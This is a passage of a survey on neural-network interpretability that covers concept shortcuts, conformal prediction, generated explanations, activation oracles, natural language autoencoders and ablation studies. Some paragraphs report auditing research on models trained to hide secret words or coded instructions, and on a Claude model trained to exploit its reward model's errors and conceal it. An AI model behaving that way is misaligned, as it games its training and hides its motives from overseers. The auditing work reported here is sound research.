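| Remedy, in addition to separate processing | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
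| Entropy penalty and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any of these remedies, the systems achieved F1 scores of 85, 99 and 98 per cent on the sums but read almost no digits correctly.

Reconstruction fails here because a network that swaps the digits' names, so that each digit still has its own, loses no information and can redraw them all. It does penalise a network that reads two different digits as the same one, because the network can't redraw both from a single concept. In theory, labels for every concept in every combination rule out all but the correct reading, so the low scores for labels alone mean that the labels were incomplete or that the networks didn't learn to follow them. Semantic Loss benefits least from the combined remedies, probably because a separate part of the network predicts the sum and can get it right even when the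 concepts are wrong.

#### Several tasks at once

Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. On a dataset with only three different digit pairs, training on addition alone gave digit F1 scores of about zero, and training on multiplication alone gave scores between 38 and 78 per cent. Training on both tasks raised the scores to at least 98 per cent for all three systems.

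What a network learns depends on the choice of tasks and examples. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues discuss training on the sums of just two digit pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2), and claim that adding the product as a second task leaves only the correct reading of the digits. That can't be right, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits, so a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20.

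The same happens with the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3). Requiring the product as well reduces the 12 assignments to four, since the digits within each pair can still be swapped. Adding the pair (1, 2), which shares a digit with each of the others, leaves only the correct assignment. With sums alone, the three pairs would also allow the assignment that swaps the digits in both original pairs. That assignment turns (1, 2) into (0, 3), which has the right sum but a product of 0 instead of 2.

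Editing the rule can have a similar effect. In the driving task, a designer could add that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that reports a red light for a pedestrian at a green light would then break a rule. This isn't possible for addition, because any change to the rule would define a different operation.

#### Concept labels on real driving scenes

The hardest test in the 2023 paper used BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the predicted actions obey the rules. They compared it with an earlier concept bottleneck that has extra unlabelled concepts and doesn't use the rules. The scores are average F1 in per cent.

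| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raise the concept score by 21 points but lower the action score by about three. The concept score, around 60, is still low, partly because the labels are poor. For many left turns, for example, annotators had marked the concepts needed to justify the turn as absent. The concept bottleneck scores slightly higher on concepts than any version of DeepProbLog and almost as high on actions as the best version. On this task, the fixed rules guaranteed consistent decisions but did not produce better concepts.

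Labels are expensive, and in the worst case a network needs them for every combination of concepts. Prototypes can reduce the number of labels needed. *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2025 paper on prototype-based neuro-symbolic systems, describes a system that represents each concept by a prototype, the average of the network's internal vectors for a few labelled examples. The system assigns a new input to the concept with the nearest prototype. According to the 2025 overview, a single labelled example per concept can reduce shortcuts as much as complete labels do, if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's activations. This condition is hard to meet in driving scenes, where a pedestrian can be a few dark pixels at the side of the road.

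The overview also includes a table showing which remedies have prevented all shortcuts on each benchmark. Concept labels and prototypes succeeded on digit addition and on two sets of artificial pictures. All four remedies with results on the driving scenes failed: concept labels, prototypes, the entropy penalty, and pseudo-labels that the system derives from the answers. Most of the other entries are question marks. The table also lists reconstruction as successful on digit addition, but this does not hold for all addition tasks, because reconstruction failed on MNIST-EvenOdd.

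### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

When a task can't rule out shortcuts, training several networks and comparing their readings can at least indicate which concepts are in doubt. In the two-bit XOR task with separate processing, one network might read a 0 correctly and another might read it as a 1. If each gives its own reading a probability of 100 per cent, their average is 50 per cent for each value, which correctly shows that the answers don't determine the bit. Methods called bears (2024) and NeSyDM (2026) use the uncertainty of such averages. The comparison fails if all the networks learn the same shortcut. If each of five networks were equally likely to learn either reading, all five would agree once in 16 times, and half of those times they would all be wrong.

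Conformal prediction also expresses uncertainty, by producing a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user runs the system on calibration examples with known answers and chooses a threshold so that the set contains the right answer in, for example, 90 per cent of new cases. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies this to both concepts and answers with a method called COCOCO. The method removes every combination of concepts that doesn't lead to an answer in the answer set, and every answer that no remaining combination supports.

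For example, suppose the answer set for two digits is {12, 13, 14} and the concept set is {(6, 7), (6, 6), (5, 6)}. COCOCO removes (5, 6) because it sums to 11, which is not in the answer set. It also removes 14 because no pair sums to 14. One pass is always enough. The removals can discard a correct entry, which weakens the guarantee. If each original set omits the correct entry at most 10 per cent of the time and the rules are correct, each revised set still contains the correct entry at least 80 per cent of the time.

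Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on DeepProbLog with eight datasets. In a chest X-ray task, the answer is the number of symptoms present. Even after training with concept labels, DeepProbLog's single best combination of symptoms was right only 47 per cent of the time. COCOCO returned 2.9 combinations on average and included the right one in 83 per cent of cases. An earlier method that revises only the answer set included the right combination in 91 per cent of cases, but it returned 5.3 combinations on average, and only 55 per cent of its results were consistent with the rules. A variant of COCOCO lets the user limit the size of the sets. With at most two answers and five combinations, the sets contained the right answer 91 per cent of the time and the right combination 89 per cent.

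COCOCO's result on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the network had no concept labels in training, is less useful than it looks. DeepProbLog gave the right sum in 72 per cent of cases but the right digits in only 13 per cent. COCOCO reduced the set of possible digit pairs from 100 to about 12, and the right pair was among them 90 per cent of the time. But there are only 100 possible pairs, so the network's digit predictions had ruled none out. The 12 are all the pairs that add up to one of the sums in the answer set, so they can be listed from the sums alone.

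The large set is still a fairer report than a single confident but wrong pair, and it would alert a user to the problem. But the method needs calibration examples with correct concept labels to produce it, and the lack of such examples is what allowed the shortcut.

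## Can a second network explain the first in words?

Explanations based on named neurons, bottlenecks or fixed rules can use only concepts that somebody has listed or named. DARPA also proposed training a second network to write explanations, which doesn't require identifying the first network's features. The second network can use any word it has learned, so it can mention a bird's red eye even if nobody has found a "red eye" neuron. But its sentences may describe the picture rather than how the first network classified it.

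### Learning to justify a label

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspection from justification in *Generating Visual Explanations*. An introspective explanation describes how the network reached its answer, for example that a bird is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the answer, for example that the bird has red eyes. They generated justifications because these may be more useful to people who don't know how the network works.

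Their system starts with a classifier that identifies birds with 84 per cent accuracy. A text generator receives 8,192 activations from one of the classifier's last layers, together with the predicted species, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It learned from the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues later used for their bottlenecks, each with five sentences written by people. Training minimises

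L = L_R − λ E[p(C | s)]

L_R is the relevance loss, which is high when the generator gives low probability to the words in the human sentences. In the second term, s is a sentence written by the generator and C is the correct species. A separate classifier reads only the sentence and estimates p(C | s), the probability that it describes that species. E is the average over the sentences the generator might write, and λ sets the weight of this term. "This is a white bird with grey wings" may be relevant to the photograph, but it gets little reward from the second term because it fits many species.

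Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions, including one that received only the photograph and one that received only the species:

| Version | Similarity to human sentences about the photograph | Rank of the correct species, out of 200 | Average rank from bird watchers, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Species only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
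| Full system | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The similarity score counts shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. The species rank shows how closely a sentence resembles human sentences about the correct species, compared with those about the other 199. For the last column, two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system produced for 91 photographs.

The full system did best on every measure, but the bird watchers only slightly preferred it. Random rankings would average 3. The species-only version came second, even though it writes the same sentence for every photograph of a species.

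None of these scores measures whether a sentence describes what the classifier did. The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining a network's decisions. Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator the wrong species for some photographs. When they gave it "painted bunting" for a cliff swallow, the sentence included colours that were not in the photograph. If the classifier makes a mistake, the generator may therefore support the wrong species with features that the photograph does not show.

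### Checking the words against the picture

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) describes a follow-up system that checks for invented details. The system cuts each sentence into phrases, such as "red belly", and turns each phrase into a vector. It then compares the vector with the visual features of candidate boxes in the picture and returns the box with the highest matching score. If the picture has no red belly, even the best score should be low.

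*Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi, 2019) describes a model by Park and colleagues (2018) that highlights the areas of a picture it attends to and writes a sentence justifying its answer. The highlighted areas are meant to be introspective, but they don't show what the network does with the information in them.

A phrase checker can detect when an explanation misdescribes the picture, but not when it misdescribes how the network classified it. If a network recognises bicycles by the shape of the frame but the generated text cites the wheels and handlebars, the checker will find both in the picture and accept the sentence. The checker was trained only to match phrases to things in an image, so it has no information about which parts the network used.

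Kuwajima and colleagues object to using one network to classify and another to explain. They argue that even if the two share features, nobody can tell whether the explanation reflects the classifier's actual inference, and that the explainer is also opaque. They prefer to list features that are strongly active in the classifier and usually active for the predicted class. For a picture of a horse, their method lists three features, which people have labelled "animal legs", "human legs, animal legs or beige" and "animals, furs or brown".

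A list is clumsier than a sentence, but each entry refers to a specific part of the classifier. Removing features that were often active for a class also reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones. The main evaluation, however, used workers' ratings, which, like the phrase checker, mostly test whether the words fit the picture. Workers judged the lists consistent with the picture in 75 per cent of answers and with the predicted label in 70 per cent.

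### Asking questions about activations

Recent explainers receive a language model's activations and answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this task LatentQA and trained a language model to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the training to a wider range of questions in *Activation Oracles*. They trained their oracles, which are also language models, to read activations from a model of the same kind, then applied them to fine-tuned versions of that model without training the oracles further.

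The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the system adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

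- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions about a text, drawn from seven existing classification tasks
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations.

An oracle could do well on these examples by recovering the text from the activations and using only that to answer. The researchers therefore tested it on information that the text did not contain, using 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow coded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent.

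In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained oracle. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly. The oracle missed most of what they had learned, although some of it may not have been present in the activations it received.

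Oracles also make mistakes without signalling uncertainty, because they aren't trained to express it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The question can suggest a plausible answer, so a fluent reply is weak evidence of what the activation contains.

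### Restricting what the explainer can use

An oracle can be made easier to check by first passing the activations through a short list of concepts. Huang and colleagues do this in their predictive concept decoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe as using a learned sparse bottleneck. A reader can see which concepts were available for an answer, and a researcher can remove one to test whether the answer changes. But as with other concept bottlenecks, the concepts may have the wrong names or carry extra information.

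Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead require the explanation to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural language autoencoder has two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor produces an approximation ĥ from z alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so it doesn't need questions with known answers.

They measure success by explained variance, as researchers do for sparse autoencoders. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The autoencoders they trained on Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

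This objective doesn't require readable text. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's output became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to its earlier style.

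The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the related words to match. They converted both descriptions into activations and added the difference between them to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The phrase checker doesn't allow an equivalent test because it can't turn an edited sentence into a change in the network.

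The autoencoder was also tested on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Auditing agents that used the autoencoder could identify the hidden motive without searching the training data. Adding a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can also be applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model with little loss of explained variance, so auditors might not need to train a new one each time.

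### Good reconstruction and wrong descriptions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. If a verbaliser always writes "mouse" for activations about rabbits and "rabbit" for activations about mice, the reconstructor can learn to reverse the names and rebuild both activations perfectly. For the same reason, networks in the digit-addition experiments could still redraw images after swapping the names of digits.

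Such a complete swap is unlikely here because the initial training ties the words to ordinary summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the models were probably not using a private code.

The objection is stronger when two descriptions are similar. For example, the autoencoder's text often indicates that Claude believes it is being tested. It does so more often for tests than for real conversations, and usually less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activation represented only that the prompt looks artificial. The text may correctly identify a difference between prompts but wrongly describe it as a belief. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*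 (2026), encourages readers to interpret it as a belief by stating that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

Some errors are easy to detect, as when a description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing true claims damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved.

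In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide more direct evidence that reconstruction can improve while descriptions become less useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Every measure of the descriptions' usefulness improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and the method used to solve a maths problem.

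Copying the input can account for much of a high reconstruction score. One version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, while the standard version copied 2.8. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an explained variance of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the version with descriptions.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements during the last 50 training steps. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The model that judged the statements could check them only against the text and its likely continuations. It was told to ignore claims about the internal state of the model being explained, which are the claims a reader most needs to check.

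The descriptions did reveal some information that Qwen3-8B could not reliably report from the text itself. In almost all of the 32 versions of the question, the model predicted an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. But the verbaliser was initially trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model, and may have learned from them to make inferences that Qwen3-8B does not.

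### Describing what caused an answer

An accurate description of an activation can still leave out why the model gave its answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by editing prompts and observing whether the model's behaviour changed. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described a computer function called with 10 and 2 as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11.

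The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had contributed to the error. A justification might include the true fact that "min" was 2 but omit the names' influence on the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which would change a model's behaviour. They always gave it the conversation, and in some trials they also let it use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model tested. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results.

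The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the researchers edited and the behaviour they were trying to explain, but rarely connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal relationship in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

This helps explain why the same tools did better at finding secret words. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary answer is often already in the prompt, among many other details that had no effect, so an explanation that mentions it doesn't show that it mattered.

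Supporters of natural language autoencoders can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that Opus could guess the cause in this and the three other case studies they examined from a description of the behaviour alone.

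Their experiment also didn't allow the predicting model to edit prompts or activations, so it isn't evidence against tests such as changing "rabbit" to "mouse". It fits another result from Bazzani and Mossing, who used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor adding activations from other layers and positions improved these judgements. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. If so, no explainer could recover that information from them, however well trained.

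## Does the network use the concepts extracted from it?

A network can represent a concept strongly and hardly use it. Take a layer with two neurons whose activations are (3, 1), and an output that adds them up with weights of 0.2 and 2:

0.2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2.6

Suppose the concept "wheel" lies along the first axis, so the first activation measures how strongly it is present. Setting that activation to zero removes the concept but lowers the output only to 2.0, while setting the second activation to zero lowers it to 0.6. A search for concepts in this layer would easily find "wheel" because its activation is three times as large as the other, yet "wheel" contributes less than a quarter of the output.

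A concept with a large weight can also contribute nothing if it is absent from the picture. If another picture produces the activations (3, 0), the second concept, with its weight of 2, contributes 2 × 0 = 0. The network therefore uses a concept for a particular answer only if the concept is present and the later layers respond to it.

Network Dissection and linear probes test only for presence, and their results depend on the labelled examples as well as on the network.

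### One network, two probe datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of examples affects an explanation. The researchers used each of three methods to explain the same 365-class scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) as the probe dataset and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden, the dataset used by Network Dissection.

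The simplest method fits a weighted sum of concepts to the network's answers. For hockey arenas, the resulting concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with the ADE20k image dataset, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For corn fields, "dog" had a high weight with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. It labelled neuron 239, for example, "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Such a neuron might be polysemantic and respond to both concepts, with each dataset revealing only one. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because the label from one dataset usually had an IoU below the 0.04 cut-off on the other. But a concept that is rare in a dataset gets a low IoU there even if the neuron responds to every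 example of it, because the neuron's responses to everything else enlarge the union.

The third method was TCAV. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers learned one direction from ADE20k and another from Pascal. Both directions detected the concept well, with an average AUC above 85 per cent, but they were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The network may respond differently to each direction, so their TCAV scores may differ too.

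Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for pictures like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data. Few datasets have concept labels, so researchers often can't follow this advice. The study tested each method on only one network. Still, the network recognises a hockey arena in the same way whichever probe dataset a researcher picks, so the two lists of concepts can't both be a full account of how it does so.

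In the same study, 82 per cent of 125 crowd workers preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Some methods use hundreds of concepts or even more than a thousand. The workers recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present in a picture when they had 8 to look for, but only 57 per cent when they had 32, which also took them more than twice as long. An explanation short enough for people to accept will therefore often leave out some of the concepts the network uses.

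The researchers also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a standard image network and measured normalised average precision, which is higher when the right pictures are ranked first and is adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species.

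One method explained "bathroom" by five concepts, all of them harder to learn than "bathroom" itself:

| | Normalised average precision |
|---|---|
| **Bathroom** | **43.3%** |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it may not be using bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. Its "bathtub" score could even come from features that identify the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore hold that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are learnable.

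This conclusion is too strong, because weak clues can add up. If three independent clues are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, because the full network was trained on them, while each concept had only a linear classifier. A concept that is hard to learn is a reason for suspicion, but to establish whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change something and see whether the network's answer changes.

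### Switching off neurons

The most direct change is to force a neuron to output zero. Early results made this look unpromising. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that neurons highly selective for one class contribute little to a network's overall accuracy. Chen, Ding and colleagues agreed in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) that interpretable neurons are not critical to how well a network generalises.

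Switching off a single neuron can barely change a network's overall accuracy yet greatly reduce its accuracy on particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off a neuron that responds to beds in a network with 365 scene classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

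Zhou and colleagues then removed several neurons in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing neurons at random made almost no difference. Finzel and colleagues' test of their rules lacked this comparison with random removal.

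*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) combined such tests with concept labels for neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, the four most important for recognising a ski resort matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how accurately the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

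| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four neurons most important to ski resorts lowered accuracy on that class to 64.0 per cent. The pattern held for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 neurons most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the neurons on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

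These figures are strong evidence that the network relies on those neurons, but they don't show whether names such as "snow" are accurate. Bau and colleagues checked the labels more directly in a network that generates pictures, where the effect of an edit is visible, whereas a classifier outputs only scores. When they switched off 20 "tree" neurons in a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared and the buildings behind the trees came into view.

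### Removing extracted concepts

A concept spread over many neurons has no single neuron to switch off. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, describe an approach that Charles River Analytics developed with funding from the DARPA program. It has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder at three or four depths of the network. Each one compresses a layer's activations into a small number of maps and rebuilds the activations from them. The loss mainly penalises changes to the network's final answer, and it also favours smooth, sparse maps that people can interpret.
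2. Run many pictures through the network, setting each map to zero with a probability of 0.1.
3. Record the average value of each map as high or low, together with the network's answer.
4. Fit a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Here the maps at one depth depend only on those at the depth before.

The Bayesian network then gives the effect of setting a map x on an answer y:

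effect = P(y | do(x)) − P(y)

The notation do(x) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that somebody sets x rather than observes it. The researchers average the effect of setting x over the values x can take.

In a network that detects pedestrians, a map that follows a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, while a map that marks feet had an effect of 0.0007, less than a hundredth as large. The network represents feet, but this representation hardly influences its answer. A list of the concepts found in the layer would include both without showing this difference.

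Harradon and colleagues named the maps by looking at similar pictures, so the names have not been tested separately. They also measured the effects in the network with the autoencoders inserted, so the results apply to the original network only as far as the two networks behave alike.

### Transplanting concepts between faces

Another way to test extracted concepts is to copy them from one input to another. In July 2026, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, tried this on a deepfake detector, a network that classifies pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They extracted 16 concepts from one of its late layers, with two directions for each. One direction detects whether the concept is present, and the other, sᵢ, is the direction to add when inserting the concept. They write a picture's activations as

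x = x₀ + u₁s₁ + … + u₁₆s₁₆

where x₀ is a neutral point at which every concept is exactly on the threshold of detection, and each u is the amount of one concept. To clone concepts, they keep x₀ from a source picture and insert the amounts u from a target picture. If these amounts determine the answer, the detector should now treat the source like the target. It gave the target's answer 87.34 per cent of the time. In a second test, adding or removing chosen concepts corrected 99.8 per cent of the detector's mistakes.

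Both figures need a baseline. About 78 per cent of the test pictures are fake, so if the researchers drew pairs at random and the detector were always right, two pictures would share an answer about 66 per cent of the time (0.78² + 0.22²) without any transplant. The paper doesn't report a second useful control, transplanting 16 random directions. About 25 dimensions hold over 90 per cent of the variation in this layer, so almost any 16 directions might carry much of the answer, as they did in the random-projection bottlenecks. The second result is weaker than the first because there are only two possible answers, and a large enough push towards the other one will always correct a mistake.

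The individual concepts are more informative. Vanian and colleagues measured how sensitive the "real" score is to each one:

| Concept | Name | Pictures in which it is active | Sensitivity of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | real-skin | all | 0.73 |
| c6 | background | all | −0.13 |
| c13 | none | none | 0.98 |

The first two concepts are equally common, but only c0 has much influence. The detector is very sensitive to c13, but c13 never occurs, so it can't have contributed to any of the answers. Neither a presence score nor a sensitivity score therefore measures whether the network uses a concept.

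Some of the names are also doubtful. The researchers call c4 "fake-forehead", but it is active in nearly every real picture and overlaps far more with hair (IoU 0.30) than with skin (0.04).

### Changing the picture instead of the network

A researcher can also leave the network alone and change the concept in the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

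CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is a picture and E is the average over pictures. The first term is the average output after adding the concept to every picture, with all else unchanged, and the second is the average after removing it.

Their simplest experiment used pictures of a single bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and the researchers could recolour any bar and leave the rest of the picture as it was. They made colour more or less closely related to the answer in the training data:

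| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Difference in averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth column compares the network's average output for red bars with its average for green ones, without recolouring anything. In the first row, a network that ignores colour and always classifies direction correctly outputs "horizontal" for 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green ones. The difference is 0.2 even though colour has no effect on the output.

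TCAV scores ignore the size of each change, so they aren't on the same scale as the true effect. They can still be high for a concept that doesn't affect the network's answer. When 90 per cent of horizontal bars and 10 per cent of vertical ones were red, changing a bar's colour never changed the network's answer, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

Photographs are harder to edit than pictures of bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept, and used these pairs to estimate the concept's effect on the network's output. In one test they pasted an object into scenes of bathrooms and showers, so they knew the true effect. With the object in 99 per cent of the bathrooms and 1 per cent of the showers, the true effect was 0.694 and the estimate was 0.651. A second version of the method, which edits existing pictures, gave an estimate of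 only 0.345.

The generative model can learn the correlations it is supposed to remove. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. The researchers suggest two checks: the class itself should have a large effect when treated as a concept, and a random label should have almost none. Their model passed both on pictures of coloured digits, but they warn that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct.

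Unlike an ablation, an input edit measures the effect of a property of the picture through every route in the network. It doesn't identify the neurons or directions responsible, but it can serve as a standard for checking methods meant to find them.

### Edited restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built such a standard for text, called *CEBaB*. They asked crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating drops from four stars to two. The collection has 15,089 texts, each rated by five people. In 99 per cent of the edits, most of the raters agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

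The researchers trained several language models to predict the star rating. Running a model on both versions of a review gives the edit's true effect on that model. An explanation method must estimate this effect without seeing the edited version, and its error is the average distance between its estimates and the true effects.

Changing the food from bad to good raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.90 stars on average, and raised people's ratings by 1.84. Changing the service affected BERT's ratings more than people's (1.42 compared with 0.98), while changing the noise affected both about equally (0.75 and 0.72).

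Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including TCAV, against a simple baseline. To estimate how the model's score for a review would change if the food were bad, the baseline finds a different review with bad food and otherwise similar ratings, runs the model on it and subtracts the original review's score. The baseline was the best overall at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. One method, which removes a concept from the activations by repeatedly training linear classifiers and deleting the directions they use, tied with the baseline on direction alone.

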